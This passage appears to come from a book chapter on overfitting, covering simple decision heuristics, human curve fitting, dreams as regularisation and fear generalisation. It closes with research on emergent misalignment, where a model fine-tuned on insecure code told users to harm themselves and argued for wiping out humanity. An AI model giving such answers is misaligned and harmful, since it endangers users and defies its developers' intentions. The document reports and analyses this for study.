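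Stopping speed showed a similar reversal. Children who stopped faster had more activity in frontal and parietal regions, as earlier studies had found. Within a child, activity in these regions was on average higher when stopping was slower. The group pattern was therefore replicated in thousands of new children, but it predicted the wrong direction for changes within a child. The evidence on button presses is more direct, because the researchers could time each press but had to infer stopping speed from a statistical model.

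Averaging the within-child results also hid differences among the children. Mistry and colleagues divided them into 2,487 whose expectation of a stop signal fell as trials passed without one, and 1,936 whose expectation rose. In half of the brain networks, the link between activity and stopping speed had opposite signs in the two groups. In one network that helps detect important events, the effect in the first group was twice the average for all the children, while the second group showed no significant effect. The researchers used the same model to sort the children and to estimate their stopping speeds, so sorting them by an independent method would be a useful check.

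## Simple rules that predict better than regression

Statistical models are usually built to use all the available information, but Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people often predict better by ignoring some of it. Psychologists had long explained mental shortcuts as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy, which implies that a person with unlimited time should weigh up everything. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that when past cases are few, weighing up everything can make predictions worse, because the person must estimate the weights from those cases, and the estimates partly reflect noise. A shortcut can then be the better choice even for someone with unlimited time.

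### Two ways to compare two cities

Two of these shortcuts are rules for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. Both use cues, which here are yes-or-no facts about each city. Suppose someone knows four cues about two invented cities:

| Cue | Validity | Arnholt | Belmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| Football team in the top league | 0.80 | No | Yes |
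| University | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Trade fair | 0.70 | No | Yes |

A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when only one of the two cities has the feature. If a person knows 40 pairs with exactly one state capital, and the capital is the larger city in 36 of them, the validity is 36/40 = 0.9.

Tallying means counting the features each city has and choosing the city with more. It treats all features as equally important. Here it chooses Belmar, which has three features to the other city's two.

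Take-the-best has three steps:

1. Go through the cues from the highest validity to the lowest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the cities differ.
3. Choose the city that has the feature.

Here the first cue separates the cities, so take-the-best picks Arnholt without using the football team or the trade fair. A linear regression would give each cue a weight and add the weights up, so it would choose Belmar only if the football team and the trade fair together outweighed being a capital.

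Regression also adjusts for overlap between cues, which neither simple rule does. If most capitals have universities, for example, learning that a capital has one adds little.

### Twenty datasets and the size of cities

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested both rules against linear regression on 20 datasets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. The researchers tested every method on held-out data. Earlier studies of tallying had used held-out data only for regression, which put regression at a disadvantage.

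On average, regression fitted the training data best but predicted worst, while take-the-best predicted best. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences to guess how the two would compare. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while regression and tallying used 7.7. This comparison slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because a person must first learn the validity of every cue to put them in order, and saves effort only when making each decision.

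A second contest seemed to show that the rule succeeds only with small samples. In 2003 Chater, Oaksford, Nakisa and Redington tested take-the-best against a neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. The task was again to compare city populations. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when trained on up to 40 per cent of the cities, but did worse than them when trained on more.

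But Chater and his co-authors had tested the methods on all the cities, including those in the training sample. If p is the share of cases used for training, then

reported accuracy = p × accuracy on training cases + (1 − p) × accuracy on new cases

Suppose a complex method always gets 100 per cent of training cases and 70 per cent of new cases right, while a simple rule gets 76 and 75 per cent. If a tenth of the cases are used for training and both methods are scored on all the cases, the complex method gets 73 per cent right and the simple rule 75.1. If four fifths are used for training, the scores are 94 and 75.8. The complex method then appears more accurate, although it is still worse at predicting new cases.

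Brighton reanalysed the contest in 2006, testing only on held-out cities. Take-the-best then beat all its rivals at every sample size. This was also the usual result across the 20 datasets.

### Why ignoring overlap can help

Take-the-best can beat the rival methods only by having lower variance. Low bias cannot explain its success, because the rival methods can reproduce practically any pattern of answers that it can give.

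A more elaborate version of take-the-best shows how accounting for overlap between cues adds variance. After choosing each cue, it recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs still undecided. This fits the training data better but leaves fewer pairs for each estimate. Suppose there are 100 independent training pairs, and each cue separates half of any group of pairs. The original rule estimates the fifth cue's validity from about 50 pairs. The elaborate version has only about six pairs left by then, and the fifth cue separates about three of them. For a true validity of 0.7, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.26, so the order of the later cues is largely due to chance. In the city task, this version predicted about as well as the complex methods, and worse than the original.

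Ignoring the overlap between cues improves predictions only in some environments. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best, which ignores overlap, with a more elaborate version that accounts for it, in two artificial environments. In the first, the cues were unrelated to one another, and the elaborate version predicted better because its variance was lower, even though take-the-best had no bias. In the second, the cues were closely related, like different cut-offs on a single scale, and take-the-best predicted better. Early research found that tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, there were ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues were correlated.

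Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, describe two ways for retailers to predict which past customers will buy again. One fits a detailed probability model to each customer's purchases. The other is a simple rule that counts a customer as inactive after a fixed period, such as nine months, without a purchase. In a 2008 study of three industries, the detailed model correctly classified 75 per cent of clothing customers, 74 per cent of airline customers and 77 per cent of music customers. The simple rule correctly classified 83, 77 and 77 per cent, respectively.

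Experienced managers supplied the cut-off periods in that study. The rule left out most of the purchase data, but it included knowledge that the detailed model lacked.

### The Bayesian reply

The main objection to Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument centers on prior knowledge. Ridge regression, as explained earlier, amounts to starting with a prior belief that the coefficients are close to zero. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) prove that Bayesian inference turns into tallying or take-the-best as such a prior becomes infinitely strong.

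In the model of tallying, the analyst already knows each cue's direction, for example that being a capital is a sign of a larger population. The prior for each weight is the same bell curve, centred on zero with the negative half cut off. Before the analyst sees any data, the expected weight is the same for every cue, at about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the full bell curve. The narrower the curve, the less the data can move the weights away from this shared value. As the curve's width approaches zero, the weights become tiny but equal. Only their relative size matters when comparing two cities, so the model just counts the cues that favour each city.

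Parpart and colleagues model take-the-best using a prior against adjusting for overlap between cues. As this prior becomes infinitely strong, the model weights each cue only by its own validity. They then add the rule of deciding by the single strongest cue, so the prior accounts for only part of take-the-best.

Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, with a prior so weak that it has no effect. Parpart and colleagues tried a range of prior strengths on the same 20 datasets. A prior of middling strength predicted better than either extreme on all 20, both in the model that leads to tallying and in the one that leads to take-the-best. An unreliable difference between two cues still contains some information, and a middling prior gives it a small weight instead of discarding it.

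Regression even beat tallying when both methods knew the cues' directions in advance. With few training cases, regression can easily get a direction wrong, for instance by treating capitals as smaller than other cities. When the methods had to learn the directions from the data, Parpart and colleagues again found cases where the simple rules beat regression.

The amount of data matters too. In one dataset, the task is to use ten cues to predict which of two houses sold for more. The dataset has 22 houses, which form 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted better than regression with 20 training pairs but worse with 100. This reversal is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers randomly divided the pairs, not the houses, into training and test sets. With 100 training pairs, each house appears in about nine of them and also in the test. A flexible model can partly fit the quirks of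 individual houses and so predict better when the same houses appear in the test, much as the complex methods did in the city contest. The result for middling priors is more reliable, because it also held with ten training pairs, when a typical house had appeared once or not at all.

Parpart and colleagues identified the best penalty strength from the test results, but in practice a person with 20 past cases has to choose one beforehand. The heart attack research showed that estimating a penalty from a small sample is unreliable. A person who uses a fixed rule avoids that problem but never learns how much the cues differ.

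Both sides make concessions. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that every rule fails in some environments and that more data can change which method is best. Brighton and Gigerenzer add that people looking for a good model should consider both complex and simple ones. Parpart and colleagues accept that the rules often work well, and suggest this is because the rules' extreme priors resemble the structure of many real problems. They also allow that the brain may use such rules because the intermediate models are too hard to compute.

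They still disagree about whether discarding information can be the best policy when using it takes no extra effort. Parpart and colleagues have the stronger case, since a learner with a suitable prior can give doubtful information as little weight as it deserves. But their argument does not undermine the result of the 1999 contest, in which two very simple rules predicted better than a standard statistical method.

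The number of cues a rule uses is a poor measure of how much effort it saves. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying, and did worse with it under time pressure, even though take-the-best uses fewer cues. They attribute this to the attention needed to pick out one cue and ignore the rest. When they changed the display to make the relevant cue easier to find, take-the-best became the faster rule.

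### Do people overfit curves?

The contests compared methods run on a computer, so they cannot show whether people avoid overfitting. Psychologists have tested this more directly by asking people to find the curve underlying a set of noisy points.

Little and Shiffrin (2009), in *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, showed five psychology graduate students 108 graphs each. Each graph had 6, 16 or 52 points, scattered around a curve that could be anything from a straight line to a fifth-degree polynomial, or a sine wave. The students marked where they thought the true curve lay at 15 positions, then adjusted their marks until they were satisfied. All the points stayed visible, so poor memory could not make the answers simpler.

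All five students favoured simple curves. Three leaned towards sloping straight lines and two towards flat ones, but all of them drew more complex curves when the points required it. A statistical analysis of the same points also selected simple curves for many of the graphs, so most of this preference was justified. Five graduate students are too few to represent people in general, and *Individual Differences in Explaining Noisy Data* (Little and Shiffrin, 2010) later reported that some people draw simple polynomials, while others stay close to the nearby points.

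People who choose between finished curves seem more inclined to overfit. Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014), in *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, showed 16 graphs of two made-up properties of minerals to 75 people, who chose among the best-fitting polynomials of degrees 1 to 4 for each graph. Degree 2 was right for half the graphs and degree 3 for the rest, according to two standard criteria that penalise extra coefficients. The participants chose an average degree of 2.72, when the correct average was 2.5.

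This overfitting was small and did not occur on every kind of graph. The average choice was 2.59 where 2 was correct and 2.85 where 3 was correct. Random choices would also move both averages towards 2.5, but they could not raise the overall average above 2.5. Half of the participants had to pick the curve that best represented the points, and the other half had to pick the curve that would best predict a new sample. The two groups chose equally complex curves, which suggests that mentioning new data did not make people more cautious.

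Johnson and colleagues then kept the same curves but moved the points, so that the straight line fitted slightly better than the others. The average choice of a new group fell to 2.12. The data therefore did affect people's choices, but they still chose curves that were too complex, since the best answer was now 1 every time. In a third experiment, people rated only how closely each curve followed the points, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the straight lines 51.5 and the cubic curves 54.1, although the straight lines fitted better. This suggests that people chose overly complex curves because they took complexity itself as a sign of a good fit.

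*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports that people tend to prefer simpler explanations. In one version of the experiment, people saw ten dots and had to say whether they were scattered around a single fixed point or around some unknown point on a line. The line is the more flexible explanation because it could produce dots in more places. When the evidence was nearly balanced, people tended to choose the fixed point. In the same study, people kept their preference for simplicity in tasks where it lowered their scores, whereas certain artificial neural networks did not.

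These experiments suggest that people limit the complexity of their explanations, but how much they do so is inconsistent and depends heavily on the task. None of the experiments shows that people use tallying or take-the-best to limit complexity.

### Dreams as regularisation

In *The Overfitted Brain* (2020; published in *Patterns* in 2021), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes that the brain also reduces overfitting, and that dreams evolved for this purpose. One day is much like the next, so a brain that learns only from daily life could fit its routines too closely. In his account, dreams prevent this by giving the brain distorted versions of experience to learn from.

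Engineers do something similar when they add noise to a neural network's training data. The five readings from the start show why it can help. Suppose an analyst makes many copies of them, shifts each x by random noise with variance s², and fits one straight line to all the copies. The slope becomes

10 / (10 + 5s²)

This is the ridge formula with L = 5s². Noise with a variance of 0.2 therefore acts like the mild penalty L = 1, which improved predictions slightly on average. A variance of 2 acts like L = 10, which caused underfitting. If dreams work this way, they too could be distorted enough to do harm.

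Hoel compares three features of dreams with methods for training networks. Dreams lack detail, much as dropout removes a random part of a network's input during training. They are also strange, like the altered scenes engineers use to prepare robots for the real world. Finally, they take the form of stories, which Hoel attributes to the brain generating dreams from its own model of the world, as some networks generate their own training examples.

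The strangeness of dreams is a problem for some rival theories. If dreams existed to store memories by replaying them, they should resemble real events, but Hoel cites evidence that fewer than 2 per cent of dream reports have anything to do with a specific memory. *The overfitted brain hypothesis* (Prince and Richards, 2021) discusses another theory, in which dreaming brings the brain's model of the world into line with its perceptions. Dreams should then grow more realistic over time, but they don't, and young children's dreams are plainer than those of adults. Hoel's proposal explains this better, but other explanations, such as a growing ability to imagine things, might too.

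Hoel also points to experiments on learning. Playing a repetitive game such as Tetris for hours is one of the most reliable ways to make people dream about a task, and he interprets this as the brain responding to overfitting. In another experiment, too much practice at telling visual textures apart made people worse at it, and sleep restored their performance. Fatigue in the brain areas involved could also explain this result, so it is weak evidence of overfitting.

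Sleep seems to help people generalise. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* (2018) describes infants who heard strings of nonsense syllables in which the first syllable determined the last, and who showed that they had learned the rule only after a nap. But sleep does many things besides producing dreams, so the benefit may not come from dreaming. *Mechanisms contributing to sleep-dependent memory generalization* (Lerner, Pilly and Moustafa, 2022) links the benefit particularly to non-REM sleep and reports that researchers disagree about how large the benefit is. Vivid dreams are most common in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, so the link with non-REM sleep counts against Hoel's proposal. It does not refute the proposal, because people also dream in other stages.

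Studies of dreams have mostly measured something other than generalisation. *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory* (2025) describes research in which people who dreamed about a virtual maze improved more at it than people who did not. Doing better in the same maze is closer to memorising than to generalising, and the dreamers may already have been more absorbed in the task. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance* (2023) points out that such studies show only a correlation, because the researchers did not control who dreamed about what. Hoel predicts that losing sleep, and dreams in particular, should harm generalisation more than memory. When he wrote, he knew of no animal studies that had explicitly tried to separate the two effects.

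Computer experiments can test whether dream-like distortion helps an artificial learner. In *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) trained game-playing programs on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested them on the full range of levels. After limited real play, each program continued to train on episodes it generated itself. The researchers distorted about one moment in each episode, for example by replacing parts of the scene at random or by making a goal or an obstacle suddenly appear. In games where rewards are rare, programs trained on these distorted episodes generalised better than those trained on undistorted episodes or on recorded play.

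*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) found no such benefit for a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 held conversations over ten simulated days and rewrote its notes each night from that day's transcript. In some runs, Zou first corrupted 5 to 40 per cent of the messages in the transcript. Afterwards, the model had to answer questions about the conversations and apply what it had learned about the user to new tasks, such as splitting a job into short parts for someone who only ever has 15 minutes to spare.

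Corruption did not improve performance on the new tasks in any of the 30 runs. When Zou put plausible wrong details into 40 per cent of the messages, the share of correct answers about the conversations fell from 76 to 60 per cent, because the model wrote the errors down as facts. Inserting passages from *Moby-Dick* made no consistent difference. Zou checked the notes from one of these runs and found no text from the novel, but 112 remarks that something in the transcript was corrupted.

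This is a weak test of Hoel's idea. Scores on new tasks varied so much between runs that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The model had also been trained on enough text before the experiment to recognise a stray page of *Moby-Dick*, whereas Hoel's idea concerns a brain that learns mainly from its own daily experience. And only the notes changed overnight, not the network's weights. Zou will next fine-tune a small model each night on clean or corrupted transcripts, so that the distorted text changes its weights.

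## Fear that spreads from one shock to harmless things

In Hoel's account, dreams stop people from fitting their daily routines too closely. After a frightening event, people may instead apply what they learned far too widely. Someone bitten by one dog may come to fear every dog, including the many that would never bite. This overgeneralisation resembles overfitting because the person has drawn a strong conclusion from very little data. But an overfitted model follows its training cases too closely, whereas this fear spreads far beyond the case that caused it.

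### Circles and shocks

Psychologists study how fear spreads by teaching people to fear something harmless. Lissek and colleagues introduced a task in which a circle of one size appears on a screen and a painful but tolerable electric shock often follows. The researchers then show circles of other sizes, without shocks, and ask people how strongly they expect a shock. On a graph, the ratings usually peak near the trained size and fall as the circles become less like it. Researchers have traditionally taken a steep curve to mean that the person mainly fears circles close to the trained size, and a flat curve to mean that the person overgeneralises.

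Lissek's group used rings of five sizes to test 61 American men who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. According to *Neural Substrates of Overgeneralized Conditioned Fear in PTSD*, 20 of them had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 21 had milder symptoms and 20 had few or none. A shock sometimes came with the ring at one end of the size range but never with the ring at the other end. Of the three rings in between, men with few or no symptoms gave a raised risk of shock only to the one most like the dangerous ring. The other two groups gave a raised risk to all three.

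Across all 61 men, however, the correlation between symptom severity and the flatness of the curve was only 0.15, which could easily be chance. Severity correlated more strongly with brain activity in two regions, at 0.34 and 0.36. The researchers tested the men only after their traumas, so the results cannot show whether a tendency to generalise made some of them more vulnerable to the disorder or developed along with it.

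Testing people before they fall ill could separate these possibilities, but such studies disagree. Carpentier, Hermans and Scheveneels (2024), in *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning*, cite an earlier study in which students' responses to a harmless shape predicted anxiety six months later. Their own study enrolled 655 first-year students and used unpleasant pictures instead of shocks. How widely the students generalised did not reliably predict their anxiety, stress or depression four to five months later. The test showed each circle only twice, so the measure was probably noisy, and the study could have missed a weak relationship.

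### Four ways to get a flat curve

A flat curve is also ambiguous. Suppose half of a group rate the trained circle 8 out of 10 and a very different circle 2, while the other half never learned the link and average 5 for both. The group's average falls only from 6.5 to 3.5, which would look like broad generalisation even though nobody generalised broadly.

In *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the possible causes with two experiments of 40 people each. In the first, a shock followed one circle half the time during training. In the second, a shock followed the smallest or the largest circle 83 per cent of the time, and the circle at the other extreme was always safe. On every trial, people estimated the circle's diameter before rating how strongly they expected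 a shock.

Yu and colleagues fitted a model with two main parts to each person's answers. The first describes how people learn about the trained circle:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 after a shock and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.2 after one shock and to 0.36 after two, then falls to 0.29 if no shock follows the next circle. With a learning rate of 1, the latest outcome would replace everything the person had learned.

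The other part describes how the expectation spreads:

expectation for another circle = learned expectation × e^(−c × difference in size)

Here c measures how quickly a person's expectation fades as circles become less alike. If c is 0.05 per millimetre, a circle 20 millimetres smaller than the trained one gets 37 per cent of the learned expectation. If c is 0.005, it gets 90 per cent. A person who misjudges sizes can have a flat curve even with the higher value of c. If the 20-millimetre difference looks like only 5 millimetres, for example, the circle gets 78 per cent.

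The model sorted people by what best explained their ratings:

| Explanation of the ratings | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Had not learned the link with the shock | 14 people (35%) | 4 (10%) |
| Overgeneralised | 2 (5%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Followed the circles' true sizes | 11 (27.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Followed the sizes they perceived, often wrongly | 5 (12.5%) | 18 (45%) |
| Unclear | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |

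One sentence in the paper swaps the 12.5 and 45 per cent figures, but the paper's statistical intervals and a later paragraph confirm the order in the table.

Overgeneralisation was therefore the least common explanation in both experiments. The share of people who had not learned fell in the second experiment, where the link was easier to learn, which suggests that the model can detect a failure to learn. It also sorted 95.5 per cent of 200 simulated people correctly, but this is weaker evidence because they followed the model's own rules. Yu and colleagues had not expected the share who followed perceived sizes to differ so much between the experiments, and suggest that chance differences between the samples may be the cause.

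The small number of overgeneralisers also depends on a strict definition. To count as one, a person had to keep at least 70 per cent of the learned expectation for a circle that differed from the trained size by 69 millimetres. The circles in the first experiment differed by at most 23 millimetres, and at that difference the same cut-off requires 89 per cent, so some people could have generalised quite broadly without counting as overgeneralisers. Most participants were healthy young adults, and Yu and colleagues expect that overgeneralisation may be more common among patients.

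These results make the flatter curves of the veterans with PTSD harder to interpret. A failure to learn is an unlikely explanation, because Lissek's group had left out seven men who showed no fear response to begin with. Trouble telling the rings apart is more plausible, since Yu and colleagues cite evidence that anxious patients get worse at distinguishing similar things after learning to fear one of them.

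### One bite from one dog

Even where people do overgeneralise, is it overfitting? The case for calling it that starts with the size of the sample. If a person's only encounter with a dog ended in a bite, the observed rate of bites is 1 out of 1, and a person who relied on that figure would expect every dog to bite. Suppose instead that the person starts with a prior belief worth ten encounters and one bite. After the real bite, the estimate is

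(1 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 2/11, or about 0.18

The prior works like the regularisation that pulled a restaurant with a single five-star rating towards the average for all restaurants. If the true risk is 0.1 for every dog, people who rely on one encounter will estimate it as either 1 or 0. These estimates are right on average, but their standard deviation is 0.3. With the prior, the possible estimates are 0.18 and 0.09, and the standard deviation falls to 0.03. The raw estimate has high variance, as the fourth-degree polynomial did, and a method that responds less to the data predicts better.

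But a person who fears all dogs equally also ignores real differences between them. Suppose one dog in ten bites at every encounter and the others never bite. An estimate of 0.1 for all dogs then matches the average but is wrong for every individual dog. Meeting hundreds more dogs would not help a person who kept using one figure for all of them. This is underfitting, and the remedy is a more detailed rule, such as one that accounts for growling. A person who overfitted the details of the bite might instead fear only brown dogs with red collars and walk up to a growling black one.

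The two errors can occur together. Suppose the analyst with the five readings had kept only the last, a 5 at x = 4, and drawn a flat line through it. The line would fit its one training case perfectly, including the noise, but it would also predict 5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Similarly, a person bitten by a dog may overestimate the risk because of one event, which is overfitting, and apply that estimate to every dog, which is underfitting.

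Laboratory results give more support to underfitting. If overgeneralisers gave too much weight to single events, they should have high learning rates, but the five in Yu's experiments tended to have low ones. Anxious people do not seem to learn fear especially fast either. Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, had 145 young adults learn on their smartphones which of two circles came before an unpleasantly loud noise. The more anxious participants learned the danger no faster, but they were slower to learn that the other circle was safe and slower to stop expecting the noise once it no longer came.

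Both of those correlations were small, at about −0.2, and a loud noise in headphones is far milder than a serious assault or a roadside bomb. People may well learn differently from one overwhelming event than from a dozen mild ones.

*Training Data and the Maladaptive Mind*, a 2026 preprint, describes trauma in machine-learning terms, as the result of poor training data, and proposes that children with few caregivers overfit to the ones they have. It supports this with simulations in artificial neural networks, where extreme penalties caused overcorrection and a narrow range of simulated caregivers caused overfitting. The simulations show that the analogy can be programmed, but they are not evidence that traumatised people learn this way.

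### Mistakes that avoidance protects

With more encounters, the starting belief would soon matter less. If the bitten person meets nine more dogs and none of them bites, the raw estimate falls to 1/10, and the estimate with the prior falls to 2/20, which is also 1/10. But a person who expects every dog to bite will avoid the nine dogs, so the estimate will stay at 1. On this account, the fault is missing feedback, which can preserve a false belief whether it began as overfitting, underfitting or bad luck.

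Someone who wrongly trusts a dangerous dog usually discovers the mistake, even if painfully, but someone who avoids a friendly dog doesn't find out that it is friendly. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives long experience a learning trap. They studied these traps with a game about cartoon bees, which later researchers have adapted.

Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, had 456 people play a version of it. For one player, bees with both two legs and a dotted body might be dangerous, and all others safe. Approaching a safe bee earned one point, approaching a dangerous one lost three, and avoiding a bee had no effect. Each block of 16 bees contained four dangerous ones, so a player using the correct rule earned 12 points. A player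 who avoided all dotted bees earned 8 but never lost a point, and so had no sign that this rule was too broad.

Some players learned what each bee was even when they avoided it, and others only when they approached. The researchers also varied the order of the first 24 bees. In one order, a single feature at first seemed to explain all the losses. In another, players met every kind of safe bee before a dangerous one. The table gives the share of players who followed each rule in a final test:

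| Feedback during learning | Order of early bees | Correct rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | Random | 72% | 5.3% |
| After every choice | One feature seemed to explain the losses | 72% | 8% |
| After every choice | All safe kinds came first | 83.8% | 3.7% |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48% | 21.3% |
| Only after approaching | One feature seemed to explain the losses | 40% | 42.7% |
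| Only after approaching | All safe kinds came first | 54% | 28.9% |

Misleading early losses did lasting damage only when players didn't see the outcomes of what they avoided. With full feedback, players saw the exceptions, and most corrected the rule. Meeting all the safe kinds early didn't clearly protect players, since the share using the one-feature rule was slightly higher than with a random order.

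Changing the payoffs can weaken the trap. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs for some players, who lost one point for approaching most bees and gained three for approaching the rare good ones. When players got feedback only after approaching a bee, the reversal made the odds of using the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule about eight times higher in the final test. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses made players pay more attention. Another possible explanation is that the reversal gave players feedback they would otherwise have missed. In the reversed game, a player who uses one feature to pick out good bees approaches four bad ones in every block, loses a point on each, and so discovers the mistake.

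Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, tested more directly whether missing evidence causes the trap. Players chose which patterned blocks to put on a machine. Three kinds of block earned the player a star, and one kind, such as white striped blocks, lost the player two. Only 10 per cent of the adults in the first study found the correct rule, while 69 per cent settled on a rule based on a single feature, such as avoiding everything white.

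In a later study, Liquin and Gopnik chose which blocks people saw tested. Of the adults who saw only three kinds, about as many as adults usually tried when they chose for themselves, 6 per cent gave the correct rule. Of those who saw all four kinds, 43 per cent did. Among four- and five-year-olds, the figures were 16 and 59 per cent. Missing evidence therefore makes a large difference, but it is not the whole explanation. More than half of the adults who saw every kind still failed to give the correct rule, and 29 per cent chose a one-feature rule that contradicted what they had just seen.

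Children usually escaped the trap when they chose for themselves, even though their first guesses about new blocks were much like those of adults. When adults expected a block to lose them stars, they tried it about 6 per cent of the time. Four- and five-year-olds tried such blocks about 76 per cent of the time.

None of these games involved fear, so their relevance to phobias is an inference, though a plausible one. Liquin and Gopnik give the example of a person who stops flying after one bad flight and never learns that most flights are fine. But avoidance cannot explain the flat curves in Yu's experiments, where everyone had to look at the other circles, 96 times in all, and no shock ever followed. It also cannot explain the slow learning about safety that Kerr and colleagues found. Avoidance can explain why a fear lasts for years in daily life, but something else must have made it spread.

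### When a false alarm costs less than a bite

A broad fear may also be worth its cost. Suppose a harmless encounter brings some benefit and a harmful one brings some loss. On average, approaching pays only if the risk is below

benefit / (benefit + loss)

For the bees this threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so a bee with an estimated risk of 0.18 is worth approaching. If a dog bite is 20 times as bad as a friendly encounter is good, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.18 should stay away from unknown dogs, even though that estimate already includes a sensible prior.

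This argument can justify avoiding a dog, but not believing that it will bite. In the circle experiments, people rated how likely a shock was, and a high rating did nothing to prevent one. The greater harm of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm therefore gave them little reason to expect shocks from harmless circles.

The threshold also leaves out what a person learns by approaching. A player who avoids all dotted bees gives up 4 points in every block, while testing one risks 3 points once, so the test is worth the risk when several blocks remain. Exploring was not worthwhile in Liquin and Gopnik's shorter game, which had only 16 blocks to try. The youngest children learned the rule more often than adults but finished with fewer rewards, 8.75 on average against 11.16, partly because they kept trying blocks that lost them stickers.

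Animals face the same choice with humans, some of whom feed them while others hunt them. *Predator or provider? How wild animals respond to mixed messages from humans* presents simulations in which, whenever any humans were dangerous, animals that gave more weight to their latest encounter became more likely to avoid humans. Once an animal avoided humans completely, it could not learn to stay. Complete avoidance is a serious mistake if most humans bring food and the rest do little harm, but it is sensible if even a few are hunters. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* adds that animals may fail to correct the opposite error of approaching things that harm them.

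A fear can also be right in one place and wrong in another. For a soldier in a war zone, treating every abandoned car as a possible bomb may be a good rule. At home, the same rule produces almost nothing but false alarms because the cars come from a different population. The soldier's mistake need not involve overfitting. Similarly, the schizophrenia model learned an effect of living with relatives that was correct for its own trial.

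### Simple rules in people and hidden cues in machines

The bee players' mistake fits a wider pattern. In a review of research on how people and AI systems generalise, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) conclude that people prefer simple rules even when the task needs a more complicated one. In one experiment they describe, people and rats learned equally well to sort images by a combination of two features. On new images, the people's accuracy dropped sharply but the rats' did not. The people had apparently looked for a rule about one feature at a time, while the rats compared each new image with the ones they remembered.

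According to Thalmann and Schulz, people and AI systems use the same basic methods: simple rules, similarity to remembered examples, and abstract patterns such as the order of words in a sentence. They differ mainly in how they find out which features matter. People can attend to only a few features at once, so they start with a guess, often based on past experience, and are slow to give it up. A neural network can adjust to many features at once, using whatever reduces its training error.

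A player who avoids dotted bees has left out a feature that matters, whereas a network may rely on a feature that a person would dismiss, as when it recognises cows by the green fields behind them. An ordinary test set would not expose this mistake because it is full of the same green fields, but a photograph of a cow on a beach might.

Networks that learn from a fixed set of photographs have a protection that the bee players lacked, because they receive the correct label for every training case, whatever they predict. A program that learns from the results of its own choices lacks this protection, and Rich and Gureckis showed in computer simulations that it can make the same mistake as people. Language models can also draw overly broad lessons from narrow training, even though their developers choose the examples and the models cannot avoid any of them.

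## Language models that learn too much or too little from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want.

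Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the model's answers to eight questions were misaligned. But Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two control experiments that narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have it either when the requests gave an educational reason for wanting the code. That model also learned to write insecure code, but as a way of helping the person who asked for it.

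### Rules that fit the same examples

The educational control matters because a model can fit the original 6,000 examples by following quite different rules:

| Rule | Fits the original examples | Fits the educational examples | Answer to "I feel bored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code when asked for code | Yes | Yes | Harmless |
| Harm the person asking | Yes | Poorly | Harmful |

Both rules lead to insecure code on any new coding request like those in the training data, so an analyst who held back 1,000 of the 6,000 examples and tested the model on them could not tell which rule it had learned.

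The same ambiguity can arise with a simple curve. Suppose the true relation is y = x, and a perfect instrument takes readings only at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The following rule fits every reading too, because the product is zero at all five points:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

The data contain no noise, so neither rule has fitted any. Both rules would have zero error on held-out readings at the same five points, however many the analyst took. But at x = 5, y = x predicts 5 and the longer rule predicts 125.

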